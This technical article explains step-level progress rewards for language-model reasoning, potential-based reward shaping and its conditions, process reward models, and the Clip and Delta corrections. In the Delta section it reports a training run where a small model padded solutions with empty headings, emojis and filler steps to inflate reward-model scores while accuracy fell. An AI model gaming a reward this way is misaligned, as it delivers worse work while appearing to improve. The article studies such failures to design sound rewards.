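# Step rewards built from changes in estimated success probability in language-model reasoning

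## Reasoning steps, success probabilities and step rewards

A progress reward is a training signal for language models that solve problems in written steps. Each step's reward depends on how much the step changes the estimated probability that the final answer will be correct. The reward is positive if the probability rises and negative if it falls. Researchers use progress rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model writes solutions, receives scores for them and becomes more likely to write solutions like those that scored well. They also use them in search, where a program chooses which unfinished solutions to continue. A simpler method rewards only the final answer.

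*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a language model wrote a five-step solution to a math problem. The problem is to find the ratio a/b of two nonzero real numbers, given that (a + bi)(2 − 7i) is purely imaginary. The researchers estimated the model's chance of success from the problem alone and then after each step.

| Step | Estimated chance of success afterwards | Progress reward |
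|---|---|---|
| (problem only) | 0.4 | – |
| 1. Announces that it will expand the left-hand side | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 2. (2 − 7i)(a + bi) = (2a + 7b) + (−7a + 2b)i | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3. Notes that the real part must be 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 4. 2a + 7b = 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 5. a = −(7/2)b, so a/b = −7/2 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

Only the expansion has a nonzero reward. After it, the model always finishes correctly, so the three sound steps that follow do not raise the chance of success. The rewards sum to 0.6, the last chance minus the first, because the intermediate chances cancel. Such uneven rewards are common. On a sample of problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps by two models changed the chance of success little or not at all.

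### States, values and advantages

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a sequence of states and actions. For written reasoning, *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) defines the state, also called a prefix, as the problem plus all steps so far, and the action as the next step. Let s₁ be the problem alone, aₜ be step t, and sₜ₊₁ be the prefix that ends with that step. A policy π assigns a probability to every possible next step from every prefix. Here the policy is the language model.

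The outcome reward R is 1 if the finished solution has the right answer and 0 otherwise. The return from a step is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, use one notation for outcome-level and step-level rewards. Under an outcome-level scheme, every reward before the last is zero, so the expected return is the expected value of R. A step-level scheme also gives a reward at the end of each reasoning step.

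Three quantities describe how well a solution is going:

- The value V^π(s) is the expected outcome reward when π continues from prefix s. Since R is either 0 or 1, this is the probability that π reaches a correct answer from s.
- The action value Q^π(s,a) is the same expectation after π has written step a at prefix s.
- The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the difference between them.

In many tasks the action value is awkward to compute, because an action can lead to several different states. A backgammon player who has just moved does not know what the dice will do next, and the worth of the move is an average over the positions that may follow. Text has no dice of this kind. Appending a step to a prefix yields exactly one new prefix, so the action value of the step is the value of that new prefix, and the advantage becomes a plain subtraction:

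A^π(sₜ, aₜ) = V^π(sₜ₊₁) − V^π(sₜ)

This is the number in the right-hand column of the table. By the same definition, a finished solution has value R, since nothing remains to be written. Textbooks often assign it value zero instead and give R as the reward for the last step. The last step's advantage is the same under both conventions, but the choice matters when someone adds value differences to R.

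The determinism applies to the visible text. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how reinforcement learning distributes credit over a language model's actions, Zhang (2026) notes that feeding a prefix back into a model does not restore the exact internal state in which the model first wrote it. Repeated estimates from one prefix may therefore carry some extra noise. The assumption of determinism fails more seriously for agents that browse the web or run tools, because the environment can respond differently to the same action.

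Advantages under a policy also average to zero over that policy's own choices. Suppose that just before step 2 the model has a 40% chance of writing the correct expansion and otherwise makes an error it can't recover from. The correct step then has an advantage of +0.6 and the wrong one −0.4, so the average is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. Plots of successful solutions can hide this. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves that, among runs that end correctly, the expected chance of success never falls from one token (the word or word fragment that the model writes at a time) to the next. Selecting only correct solutions would therefore be enough to produce a rising average curve.

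### How credit changes the model

Policy-gradient training samples solutions from the model, attaches a number called credit to each step, and adjusts the model's parameters so that steps with positive credit become likelier and steps with negative credit less likely. The size of each push is proportional to the credit cₜ:

∇J = E[ Σₜ cₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

J is the expected return, which equals the model's accuracy under an outcome reward. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) makes step aₜ more probable.

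The standard method credits each step with the return from that step onwards, called return-to-go credit. If the only reward, R, comes at the end, the return from every step is R, so every step of a solution gets the same credit. In the example, the decisive expansion gets as much credit as the sentence announcing it. In a solution that fails because of an arithmetic slip near the end, a good opening gets the same credit as the slip.

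Training programs usually subtract a baseline b(s) from the credit, a number that depends on the prefix but not on the step chosen there. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Averaged over the possible next steps, the baseline contributes

Σₐ π(a|s) b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all next steps sum to 1 whatever the parameters are. A good baseline does reduce the noise in a gradient estimated from a limited number of solutions.

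Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, takes each solution's reward, subtracts a baseline equal to the average reward of several solutions to the same problem, and divides the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. If four of ten solutions are correct, the baseline is 0.4, and every token of a correct solution receives 0.6 before the division. The progress rewards in the table give the same 0.6 to the second step alone. Zhang calls equal credit a crude approximation that still works for shorter solutions. The solutions discussed range from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000 on hard competition problems.

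The value V^π(s) can serve as the baseline, which makes the credit R − V^π(sₜ). Given the step just written, the average of this credit is that step's advantage. If a trainer knew the exact values, crediting each step with its advantage instead of R would therefore leave the expected gradient unchanged. Setlur and colleagues conclude that adding progress measured under the policy being trained to the outcome reward gives the same update as the outcome reward alone, except for its size. With a weight α on the progress term, the credit is Q^π + αA^π, which equals (1 + α)Q^π minus the baseline αV^π, so the expected gradient is multiplied by 1 + α and keeps its direction.

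A trainer who uses progress rewards must also decide how to credit them to steps. Own-step credit gives each step only its own progress reward, which in the example gives 0, 0.6, 0, 0, 0. Return-to-go credit gives each step the sum of the progress rewards from that step to the end. This gives 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0, 0, so the announcement in step 1 is also credited for the progress in step 2. If the values are exact and are those of the policy being trained, both kinds of credit equal the advantage on average. If the values come from another policy or an imperfect model, the two can push the policy in different directions.

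### Human labels and rollout labels

The text of a solution doesn't directly show V^π(s), so methods have to estimate it. Many use a process reward model (PRM), a trained model that scores each step or prefix of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. The meaning of a PRM's scores depends on its training labels, and researchers have used the name for models trained on two different kinds of labels.

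In the older approach, people judge whether each step is right. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had human labellers mark steps in machine-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered cases such as a valid step that is a poor suggestion. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They trained the PRM only up to the first incorrect step of each solution and scored a whole solution by the probability that all its steps were correct. When the PRM chose among many candidate solutions, its choice was right on 78.2% of a representative set of MATH problems. They tested the PRM only for selecting solutions and deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote them.

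*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) labels steps without human labellers. It defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and measures it with rollouts, which are completions sampled from a prefix to see whether they end correctly. A second language model writes eight completions from each step. The soft label is the fraction that succeed, which estimates the value under the completing model. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

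Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because these fitted an ordinary language-modelling pipeline, but hard labels measure progress only coarsely. From a prefix with a 0.4 chance of success, at least one of eight completions will succeed about 98% of the time (1 − 0.6⁸). The hard label would therefore very probably be 1 both before and after the decisive expansion, and the difference would be zero.

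Soft labels keep the difference but are noisy. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) stresses that the success probability of a prefix is never observed, and that a second batch of completions could give a different count. At a true value of 0.4, eight completions give a standard error of about 0.17. The difference between two such independent estimates has a standard error of about 0.24, so a step that leaves the success probability unchanged can easily seem to help or harm. With 128 completions per prefix, as in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.06, but this takes sixteen times as many completions.

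Wang and colleagues then used their PRM to train models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the model. With rewards at the end of each step, the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With PPO and an outcome reward model, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards thus led by about two points, but both sets of rewards came from learned models, and the comparison did not include training on a direct check of the final answer.

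### Correct steps and useful steps

A correctness label describes what the model has already written, whereas a value estimates the probability that a particular model will succeed from that point. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines its labels so that once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix also counts as erroneous. The value, however, can rise again after an error if the model notices the mistake and goes back to correct it.

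*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes a solution in which continuations sampled from early points mostly give the answer 12, while those sampled from later points give 12 less often and 18 more often. The progress rewards between those points sum to a positive number if 18 is correct and a negative number if 12 is correct.

The two standards can give different results because a step's correctness does not determine the model's chance of success. In the opening example, steps 3 to 5 are correct but earn no reward. On a hard problem, the model may have almost no chance of success even after a correct step, while on an easy one, a strong model may recover from nearly any mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses "PRM" in both senses and adopts step correctness.

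In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured how this difference affects error detection. They trained one PRM on 860,000 samples with rollout labels and another on 264,000 samples with PRM800K's human labels, then tested whether each could find the first error in a solution or recognize that there was none. The PRM trained on human labels had an average F1 score, which combines success on flawed and flawless solutions, of 56.5, while the one trained on rollout labels scored 40.1. On flawless solutions to olympiad problems, the rollout-trained PRM recognized that there was no error only 41.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the other. This is consistent with the rollout-trained PRM having learned how often models solve hard problems, and therefore giving correct steps on those problems low scores.

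The order reversed when the same PRMs had to pick the best of eight solutions, judged by final answer. The PRM trained on rollout labels averaged 65.9% over seven test sets, and the one trained on human labels averaged 64.9%. The large deficit of rollout labels in finding errors therefore did not carry over to choosing answers, though a one-point gap is weak evidence that they are better at this task. A simple majority vote among the eight answers did slightly better than either PRM, at 66.2%.

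Work on rollout labelling, such as *SCAN* (2025), often treats mismatches between rollout labels and step correctness as noise to clean up. That is right for a PRM meant to find mistakes, but only partly right for a progress reward, because a high value after a wrong step is accurate if the model really does recover from it. Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards exist to raise the rate of correct final answers, and that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach a correct answer. Progress rewards therefore share a weakness of outcome rewards. Lightman and colleagues observe that models trained on outcomes regularly reach right answers by wrong reasoning, and a progress reward will also favour a bad argument that reliably ends in the right answer.

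Even if we accept correct final answers as the goal, it remains open whether adding value differences changes which policy is best, and where the measured gains come from. On the first question, Setlur and colleagues appeal to potential functions, citing a 1999 result by Ng and co-workers on when an added reward cannot change which policies are best. Whether a given method meets that condition depends on details such as the value it assigns to a finished solution and how it credits later rewards. On the second, if adding exact progress under the model's own policy doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient, a reported improvement must come from something else: less noise, a different policy behind the values, extra computation spent on rollouts, or a changed objective.

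## When a difference of values leaves the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping adds rewards to a task so that a learner finds good behaviour sooner, but the added rewards can also teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

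Klassen shows the fault in a small example. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 per round indefinitely. The remedy is to give every position a number, called its potential, and add the change in potential to the reward for each move. If the potential rises by 3 with each position toward the goal, a move forward earns an extra 3 and a move back loses an extra 3. Moving back and forth then loses 2 per round, as it did in the original task.

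### The theorem and its conditions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this remedy works in general. Let Φ(s) be any function of the state, and add the following reward whenever the learner moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The task multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The same policies are optimal with and without the added reward. The potential can be any function of the state alone, even one unrelated to the value or anything else about the task, as long as F uses the task's γ. If γ = 1, the potential must also be zero at the end state. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, traces a similar result to work by Porteus in 1975.

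Ng and co-workers also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the task, any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, can make a suboptimal policy come out best. The proof allows any rules for moving between states. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the converse to cases where the designer knows certain things about those rules.

For written reasoning, the designer knows the rules completely, because each step extends the text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, notes that the discount γ is commonly 1, since every solution has finite length. Knowing the rules changes what the converse can tell us about text. A prefix contains its whole history, so there is only one way to reach it. For any step reward that depends on the text so far, we can therefore define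 Φ(s) as the sum of the step rewards collected on the way to s. With γ = 1, each step's reward is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s). For instance, a reward of 1 per sentence is the change in a potential that counts sentences.

Every step reward on text is thus a difference in some potential, so only the condition on the end state can guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged.

### The proof for a finished solution

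With γ = 1, the proof is a cancellation. For a solution of T steps, which ends in the finished text s_{T+1}, there are T differences. The added rewards sum to

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s_T)] = Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s₁).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The term Φ(s₁) depends only on the problem, which the model does not choose. If Φ is zero for every finished solution, shaping changes the total reward of every solution to a problem by the same amount, −Φ(s₁), and therefore changes every policy's expected return on that problem by that amount too. Shaping thus preserves the ranking of all policies, including suboptimal ones, which matters because training never reaches the optimum.

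The argument also covers agents that receive unpredictable replies from search engines or code interpreters, because the terms cancel along every path. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) give a version for such agents in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, with a potential that may depend on the entire history of the interaction. They impose the same two requirements, a matching discount and a potential of zero at the end.

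The requirement at the end is easy to overlook because many textbook tasks have a single goal. Klassen's bicycle example gives its goal a potential of 9, which does no harm because every route to the goal adds the same 9. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) examined tasks with several possible endings. It found that for an episode of N steps that starts in s₀ and ends in s_N, the discounted sum of the added rewards is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The first term depends on where the episode ends, and therefore on what the policy did.

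Grześ's counterexample has two end states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential zero, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99. Setting the potential of end states to zero fixes this, because the last move then subtracts whatever potential the earlier moves had built up. Cancelling the shaping reward on the last move alone would not be enough, because the same misleading potentials could occur one move earlier. A language model has as many end states as possible solutions, so this case is the relevant one.

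### What potential to give a finished solution

In practice trainers often give the progress rewards a weight α and add them to the outcome reward R. The total for a solution is then

R + α[Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s₁)],

and everything depends on Φ(s_{T+1}), the terminal potential. The potentials of unfinished solutions may be success probabilities under the model itself, under a separate prover policy μ, or under no policy at all.

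With a terminal potential of zero, the total is R − αΦ(s₁). This is the case that the theorem covers.

If the terminal potential is the true outcome R and the potential of unfinished solutions is V^μ, the progress rewards sum to R − V^μ(s₁). Adding them to the outcome reward with weight α gives a total of (1 + α)R − αV^μ(s₁). Since V^μ(s₁) is constant and 1 + α is positive, this total ranks policies as R does, so the best policies stay the same. If the trainer uses only the progress rewards, the total is R minus a constant. This is equivalent to ordinary shaping with a terminal potential of zero, because the reward for the last step is R − Φ(s_T) in both cases.

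The factor 1 + α does affect the best policy when the objective has another term. Many trainers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Multiplying the reward by 1 + α while β stays fixed changes the best policy in the same way as dividing β by 1 + α. With this penalty, the best policy gives each solution a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(reward/β). If the reference model succeeds 40% of the time and β is 1, the best policy succeeds 64% of the time with R alone and 83% of the time with 2R. A run with progress rewards could therefore beat an outcome-only run at the same β only because its penalty was weaker relative to its reward.

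A terminal potential of zero has no such side effect, because a constant added to every solution's reward disappears in the rescaling. In a related result, Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019) prove in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* that potential-based shaping preserves the optimality of policies that choose at random. Shaping can also be combined with soft Q-learning, a method whose objective includes a reward for randomness.

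The third possibility is to let a learned model score the finished solution. The total then contains α times that score, which varies between solutions and does not cancel. Without a separate R, the best policy writes the highest-scoring solutions, whether or not they are correct.

The following table compares the three choices on two solutions to one problem. The estimated values at the start, after the first step and after the second step are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 for the correct solution, and 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 for the wrong one. Both solutions end after a third step, with an outcome of 1 for the correct solution and 0 for the wrong one. In the last row, a hypothetical learned model gives the correct solution 0.7 and the wrong one 0.8.

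| Terminal potential | Correct solution: step rewards | Sum | Wrong solution: step rewards | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +0.1, −0.3, −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.3, −0.1, −0.6 | −0.4 |
| True outcome | +0.1, −0.3, +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.3, −0.1, −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Learned score | +0.1, −0.3, +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3, −0.1, +0.2 | +0.4 |

If the terminal potential is zero, the step rewards add up to the same sum for both solutions, so only R can separate them. If it is the true outcome, the sums differ by exactly 1, as the outcomes do, even though the wrong solution had the higher estimate at every earlier step. If it is the learned score, the wrong solution gets the larger sum.

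Adding R with α = 1 restores the right order in this example, with totals of 1.3 and 0.4. More generally, if scores lie between 0 and 1 and α is below 1, any correct solution earns more than any wrong one. A policy free to write anything would then still always be correct, but it would write only the correct solutions that the scoring model rates highest. This meets the criterion of Wu and colleagues, who prove that a process reward is safe for the best policies if and only if every action that maximises it also maximises the outcome.

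The guarantee does not hold, however, when the choice is between imperfect policies, as it is in training a real model. Suppose one policy is correct 50% of the time with an average final score of 0.3, and another is correct 45% of the time with an average of 0.9. At α = 0.5 their expected totals, leaving out the constant, are 0.65 and 0.90, so training would favour the second policy even though it is less accurate.

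### Paying for the level and paying for the change

A simpler way to use a PRM that estimates values is to reward each step with the value of the prefix it produces. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a robotics paper, likewise distinguishes direct shaping, which rewards the current level of Φ, from potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in Φ.

If each step in the table's example earned the value after it, the correct solution would receive 0.5 + 0.2 + 1 = 1.7 and the wrong one 0.7 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.3. But if the model added a sentence to the wrong solution restating its first step, leaving the estimated value at 0.7, the total would rise to 2.0 and exceed that of the correct solution. Each further restatement would add another 0.7, so the model would gain most by writing a promising opening and then stalling. If each step instead earns the change in value, a restatement earns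 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.

### Shaping as a baseline

The sum over a whole solution determines which policy is best, but a policy-gradient method also needs a credit for each step. Under return-to-go credit, the same cancellation applies to the rewards from step t onwards. With a terminal potential of zero the credit is

R − αΦ(sₜ),

and with the true outcome it is (1 + α)R − αΦ(sₜ). In both cases the potential enters only as a number that was already fixed before the model chose step t. It is therefore a baseline, with no effect on the expected gradient. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) derived this in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The return computed from shaped rewards equals the original return minus Φ(sₜ), and the advantage of every action under every policy stays as it was.

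This extends the earlier result about progress under the model's own policy, which assumed exact values. With return-to-go credit, the potential may come from a weaker model, a stronger model or a badly trained PRM. It still cancels, errors included, as long as it is a function of the prefix and the terminal condition holds. The potential may also change during training, provided the trainer fixes it before sampling each batch of solutions. Grześ notes that earlier work had already shown that learning with changing potentials is possible under mild conditions.

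On average, progress rewards that satisfy the theorem move training in the same direction as R alone. They change the size of the average update, but raising the learning rate would do the same. These rewards can therefore improve training only by changing how it proceeds from a finite number of samples.

Shaping can greatly change how noisy the gradient is, which the mean squared credit roughly measures. At a prefix from which the model succeeds 10% of the time, the mean squared credit is 0.1 with R alone and 0.09 with an exact potential and α = 1. At a prefix with a 90% chance of success, the figures are 0.9 and 0.09, so exact shaping cuts the noise tenfold. A bad potential increases the noise. If Φ is 0.9 at the prefix where the true chance is 10%, the mean squared credit rises from 0.1 to 0.73. The goal stays the same, but training may need many more solutions to make the same progress.

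Shaping also changes the update from a particular batch. If all ten solutions to a problem fail, GRPO subtracts an average of 0 from ten rewards of 0, so the rewards produce no gradient. With the values in the table and α = 1, the shaped credits for the wrong solution are −0.4, −0.7 and −0.6, so training makes all three steps less likely, especially the two that the model wrote from promising prefixes. Over many batches these updates average out to the usual gradient, but in a short run they may still help or harm. PPO can add further differences, because two sets of credits with the same average can reach its limit on policy changes at different times.

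A good potential should then be close to the value of the policy in training. The classical advice is different: Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function, V*. Klassen points out in his slides that the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero everywhere, which makes it easy to learn. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that this is circular, since it requires the solution to the task it is meant to help solve, and proposes a substitute for V*.

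For written reasoning, V* would be of little use even if it were known. Almost any prefix has some continuation that corrects its mistakes and reaches the right answer, so V* is 1 for nearly every prefix and the differences between successive prefixes are nearly all 0. Success probabilities vary from prefix to prefix only because they are those of a particular policy that can make mistakes.

### Shaping as a starting estimate

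A parallel result holds for learners that do not use policy gradients. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the best achievable return for each action in each state, and it corrects an entry each time it tries that action in that state. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared a Q-learner that received shaping rewards with potential Φ to one that received none but started with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

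Wiewiora proved by induction that, given the same experiences, both learners make the same correction at every update, so their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. If both choose actions by comparing the entries within a state, as almost all such learners do, they also behave identically. For these learners, shaping has the same effect as starting from a different table.

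The starting table can still greatly affect learning speed, so a potential that cannot change the best policy can make that policy impractical to find. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that a learner searching for a goal may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach it if the starting values are too low. With optimistic starting values in a deterministic task, the time grows only polynomially.

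The proof concerns Q-learning and related algorithms, and a language model trained with GRPO has no table of action values to initialise. But the reason for the result still applies. A quantity that is the same for every action in a state cannot affect a comparison between those actions, whether it is used as a starting estimate or as a baseline.

### From return-to-go credit to own-step credit

Own-step credit keeps only the first term of the sum, so no later term cancels Φ(sₜ₊₁). Because that potential depends on the step the model has just chosen, it can no longer serve as a baseline. The trainer also no longer maximises the usual objective for step rewards, which Pan and colleagues write as the expected sum over all steps of a solution.

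Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method of Schulman and colleagues, connects the two kinds of credit. It uses an estimated value function V as the potential. With γ = 1 and V zero at the end, the shaped reward for step t is δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the task's own reward. The credit is

δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. It works as an extra discount on the shaped rewards. At λ = 1 the sum is return-to-go credit, R − V(sₜ), and at λ = 0 it is own-step credit. For the correct solution in the example, the credits are as follows.

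| Step | Shaped reward | Credit at λ = 1 | Credit at λ = 0.5 | Credit at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| 3 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Step 2 gets positive credit at λ = 1 because the solution ended well, and negative credit at λ = 0 because the estimated value fell from 0.5 to 0.2. If the estimates are right, the two credits agree on average. The chance of success after step 2 is then 20%, so at λ = 1 the credit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for one continuation in five and 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 for the other four, which averages to −0.3. At λ = 0, the credit is −0.3 every time.

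Now suppose that the model's true chance of success after step 2 is 0.7 and the estimate of 0.2 is wrong. Return-to-go credit averages 0.7 − 0.5 = +0.2, so training encourages the step, which was good. Own-step credit is still −0.3, and more sampling from the model will not correct it. Schulman and colleagues state the general rule that credit at λ = 1 gives an unbiased gradient however poor V is, whereas a smaller λ introduces bias only when V is inaccurate.

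For this purpose, a different policy's success probability counts as inaccurate even if it is exact. A trainer who measures progress under a different policy, called a prover, and credits each step only with its own reward changes the expected gradient. Process advantage verifiers do this on purpose. If each step were instead credited with its own reward plus all later ones, the prover's values would act only as a baseline and leave the expected gradient unchanged.

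### A checklist for progress rewards

A method can reward changes in value and still fall outside the theorem. There are five common ways for this to happen.

- A learned model scores the finished solution. The score stays in the total, so the model can gain by raising it without becoming more accurate. A method avoids this if the last difference ends in zero or in the verified outcome.

- Each step gets only its own progress reward. The intermediate potentials then do not cancel. The expected gradient is safe if the potential is the exact value of the policy in training, and errors in the potential otherwise become errors in the direction of training.

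- The discounts do not match. Suppose that the shaping reward is 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) but the trainer adds up rewards without discounting. Each intermediate prefix then costs the model 0.01Φ(s), and a hundred sentences of padding at a potential of 0.5 cost 0.5 in total. This penalises length, and penalises it most on promising solutions. In the opposite case, where undiscounted differences enter a discounted return, the model earns a little for every step it lingers at a high potential. A discount that depends on the solution's length raises the same problem.

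- The trainer pays for rises and ignores falls. This is the bicycle's reward again. A model whose estimated value goes from 0.5 to 0.2 and back to 0.5 earns 0.3 for making a mistake and correcting it, and can repeat the manoeuvre. Noise makes matters worse. With the standard error of 0.24 that eight completions per prefix give, and roughly normal errors, a step that changes nothing earns about 0.1 on average once the trainer replaces negative differences with zero. Ten sentences of padding would then be worth about as much as a correct answer.

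- The trainer normalises the step rewards before adding them up. Suppose that the average step reward in a batch is 0.1 and the trainer subtracts it from every step. A solution with three steps left loses 0.3 and one with ten steps left loses 1.0, so the model has a reason to be brief. If the average is negative, it has a reason to ramble. Dividing all rewards for one problem by the same positive number is milder. It preserves the ranking of solutions to that problem and changes only how much the problem counts against others.

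## Subtracting adjacent reward-model scores: the Delta method

If each step's reward is its PRM score, a model can increase its total reward by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, saw this happen in training. They tried two corrections, one of which, Delta, uses the difference between adjacent steps' scores as the reward.

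They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, and tested it on MATH. They trained the PRM from the same starting model, using hard labels like Math-Shepherd's. Qwen2-7B-Instruct generated the eight completions from each prefix. Each solution's reward was the sum of its step scores, each between 0 and 1, plus 5 if the final answer was correct. A KL term penalized divergence from the original model.

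Accuracy fell from 24.9% to 11.2% in the first epoch (one pass through the training problems), while solutions grew longer and had more steps. In one sample, the model was asked for the tenth term of a sequence and began with brief headings such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9 although it had done none of the work. Later steps consisted of an emoji or a single word such as "nothing" and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole solution had a return of 146.42, so it must have had at least 142 steps, even if 5 of that return came from a correct answer.

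A more accurate PRM might not have prevented this. The PRM gave the meaningless steps low scores, but any score above zero adds to the sum. The high scores for empty headings may even have been correct under the labeling rule, since a heading does not stop a 7-billion-parameter model from solving the problem at least once in eight attempts.

Gao and colleagues also tested padding without any training, by taking a correct solution and appending meaningless steps such as "Step done", repeating a step from the middle, or repeating the last sentence. With summed scores, solutions with the first two kinds of padding scored far higher than the original. Subtracting a length penalty from the step scores did not fix this. Dividing the summed score by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough, because an average rises whenever the repeated text scores above it. For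 example, scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 average 0.7, but with three more copies of the last step they average 0.8.

### Clip and Delta

Let pₜ be the PRM's score after step t of a solution with T steps. In the notation for potentials, this is Φ(sₜ₊₁). The Clip method chooses a threshold η and gives step t the reward

rₜ = min(pₜ − η, 0).

Under Clip, steps that score above the threshold earn nothing and the others lose reward, so padding a solution with extra steps can never raise the total. But Clip can favour solutions with fewer steps. With a threshold of η = 0.7, a correct solution with ten steps that each score 0.6 loses 1.0, while the same text written as one step with that score loses only 0.1.

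Delta uses differences:

- rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₊₁ for every step before the last two,
- rₜ = pₜ for the second-to-last step, t = T − 1,
- rₜ = 0 for the last step, where Gao and colleagues consider the outcome reward sufficient.

The subtraction runs in the opposite direction from a progress reward, which would be the new score minus the old one. Under Delta, a step earns more if the next step scores badly. The sum from step t onwards nevertheless comes out positive, because the later scores cancel:

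(pₜ − pₜ₊₁) + (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ₊₂) + … + (p_{T−2} − p_{T−1}) + p_{T−1} = pₜ.

With weight α on the PRM's rewards, the return from step t is therefore R + αpₜ, except at the last step, where it is R. The total for the solution is R + αp₁. Gao and colleagues note that this total is bounded and that the return from a step does not depend on the scores of later steps. The runs weighted the PRM's rewards by 1 and the outcome reward by 5, which is equivalent to α = 0.2 up to an overall scale.

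### Delta and the shaping condition

The following table applies Delta to the two three-step solutions used earlier to compare terminal potentials. It shows only the PRM's part of the reward, before weighting.

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Scores after steps 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.6 |
| Delta rewards for steps 1 to 3 | +0.3, +0.2, 0 | +0.1, +0.6, 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.7 |
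| Return from steps 1 to 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0.7, 0.6, 0 |

Potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of zero gave both solutions the same sum, −0.4, because that sum depends only on the potential of the problem. Under Delta the sums differ, because the terms cancel to leave the score of the first step, which depends on what the model generated. Delta therefore does not meet the shaping condition.

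With weights of 1 and 5, any correct solution still earns more than any wrong one. The ranking of imperfect policies can still change, as it can with a learned terminal score. For example, an opening that leads to success 60% of the time and scores 0.5 has an expected total of 3.5. Another that succeeds 55% of the time and scores 0.9 has an expected total of 3.65, so the less accurate policy ranks higher.

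The total also understates the PRM's influence, because training depends on the credit for each step. Delta's reward for step t includes −pₜ₊₁, so a high score for step t + 1 lowers the reward for step t. Return-to-go credit for step t + 1 ignores earlier rewards, so that step gains from its own score without the deduction. If the trainer also counted the deduction against step t + 1, the PRM's credit for that step would be pₜ, which is fixed before the model writes the step and is therefore only a baseline.

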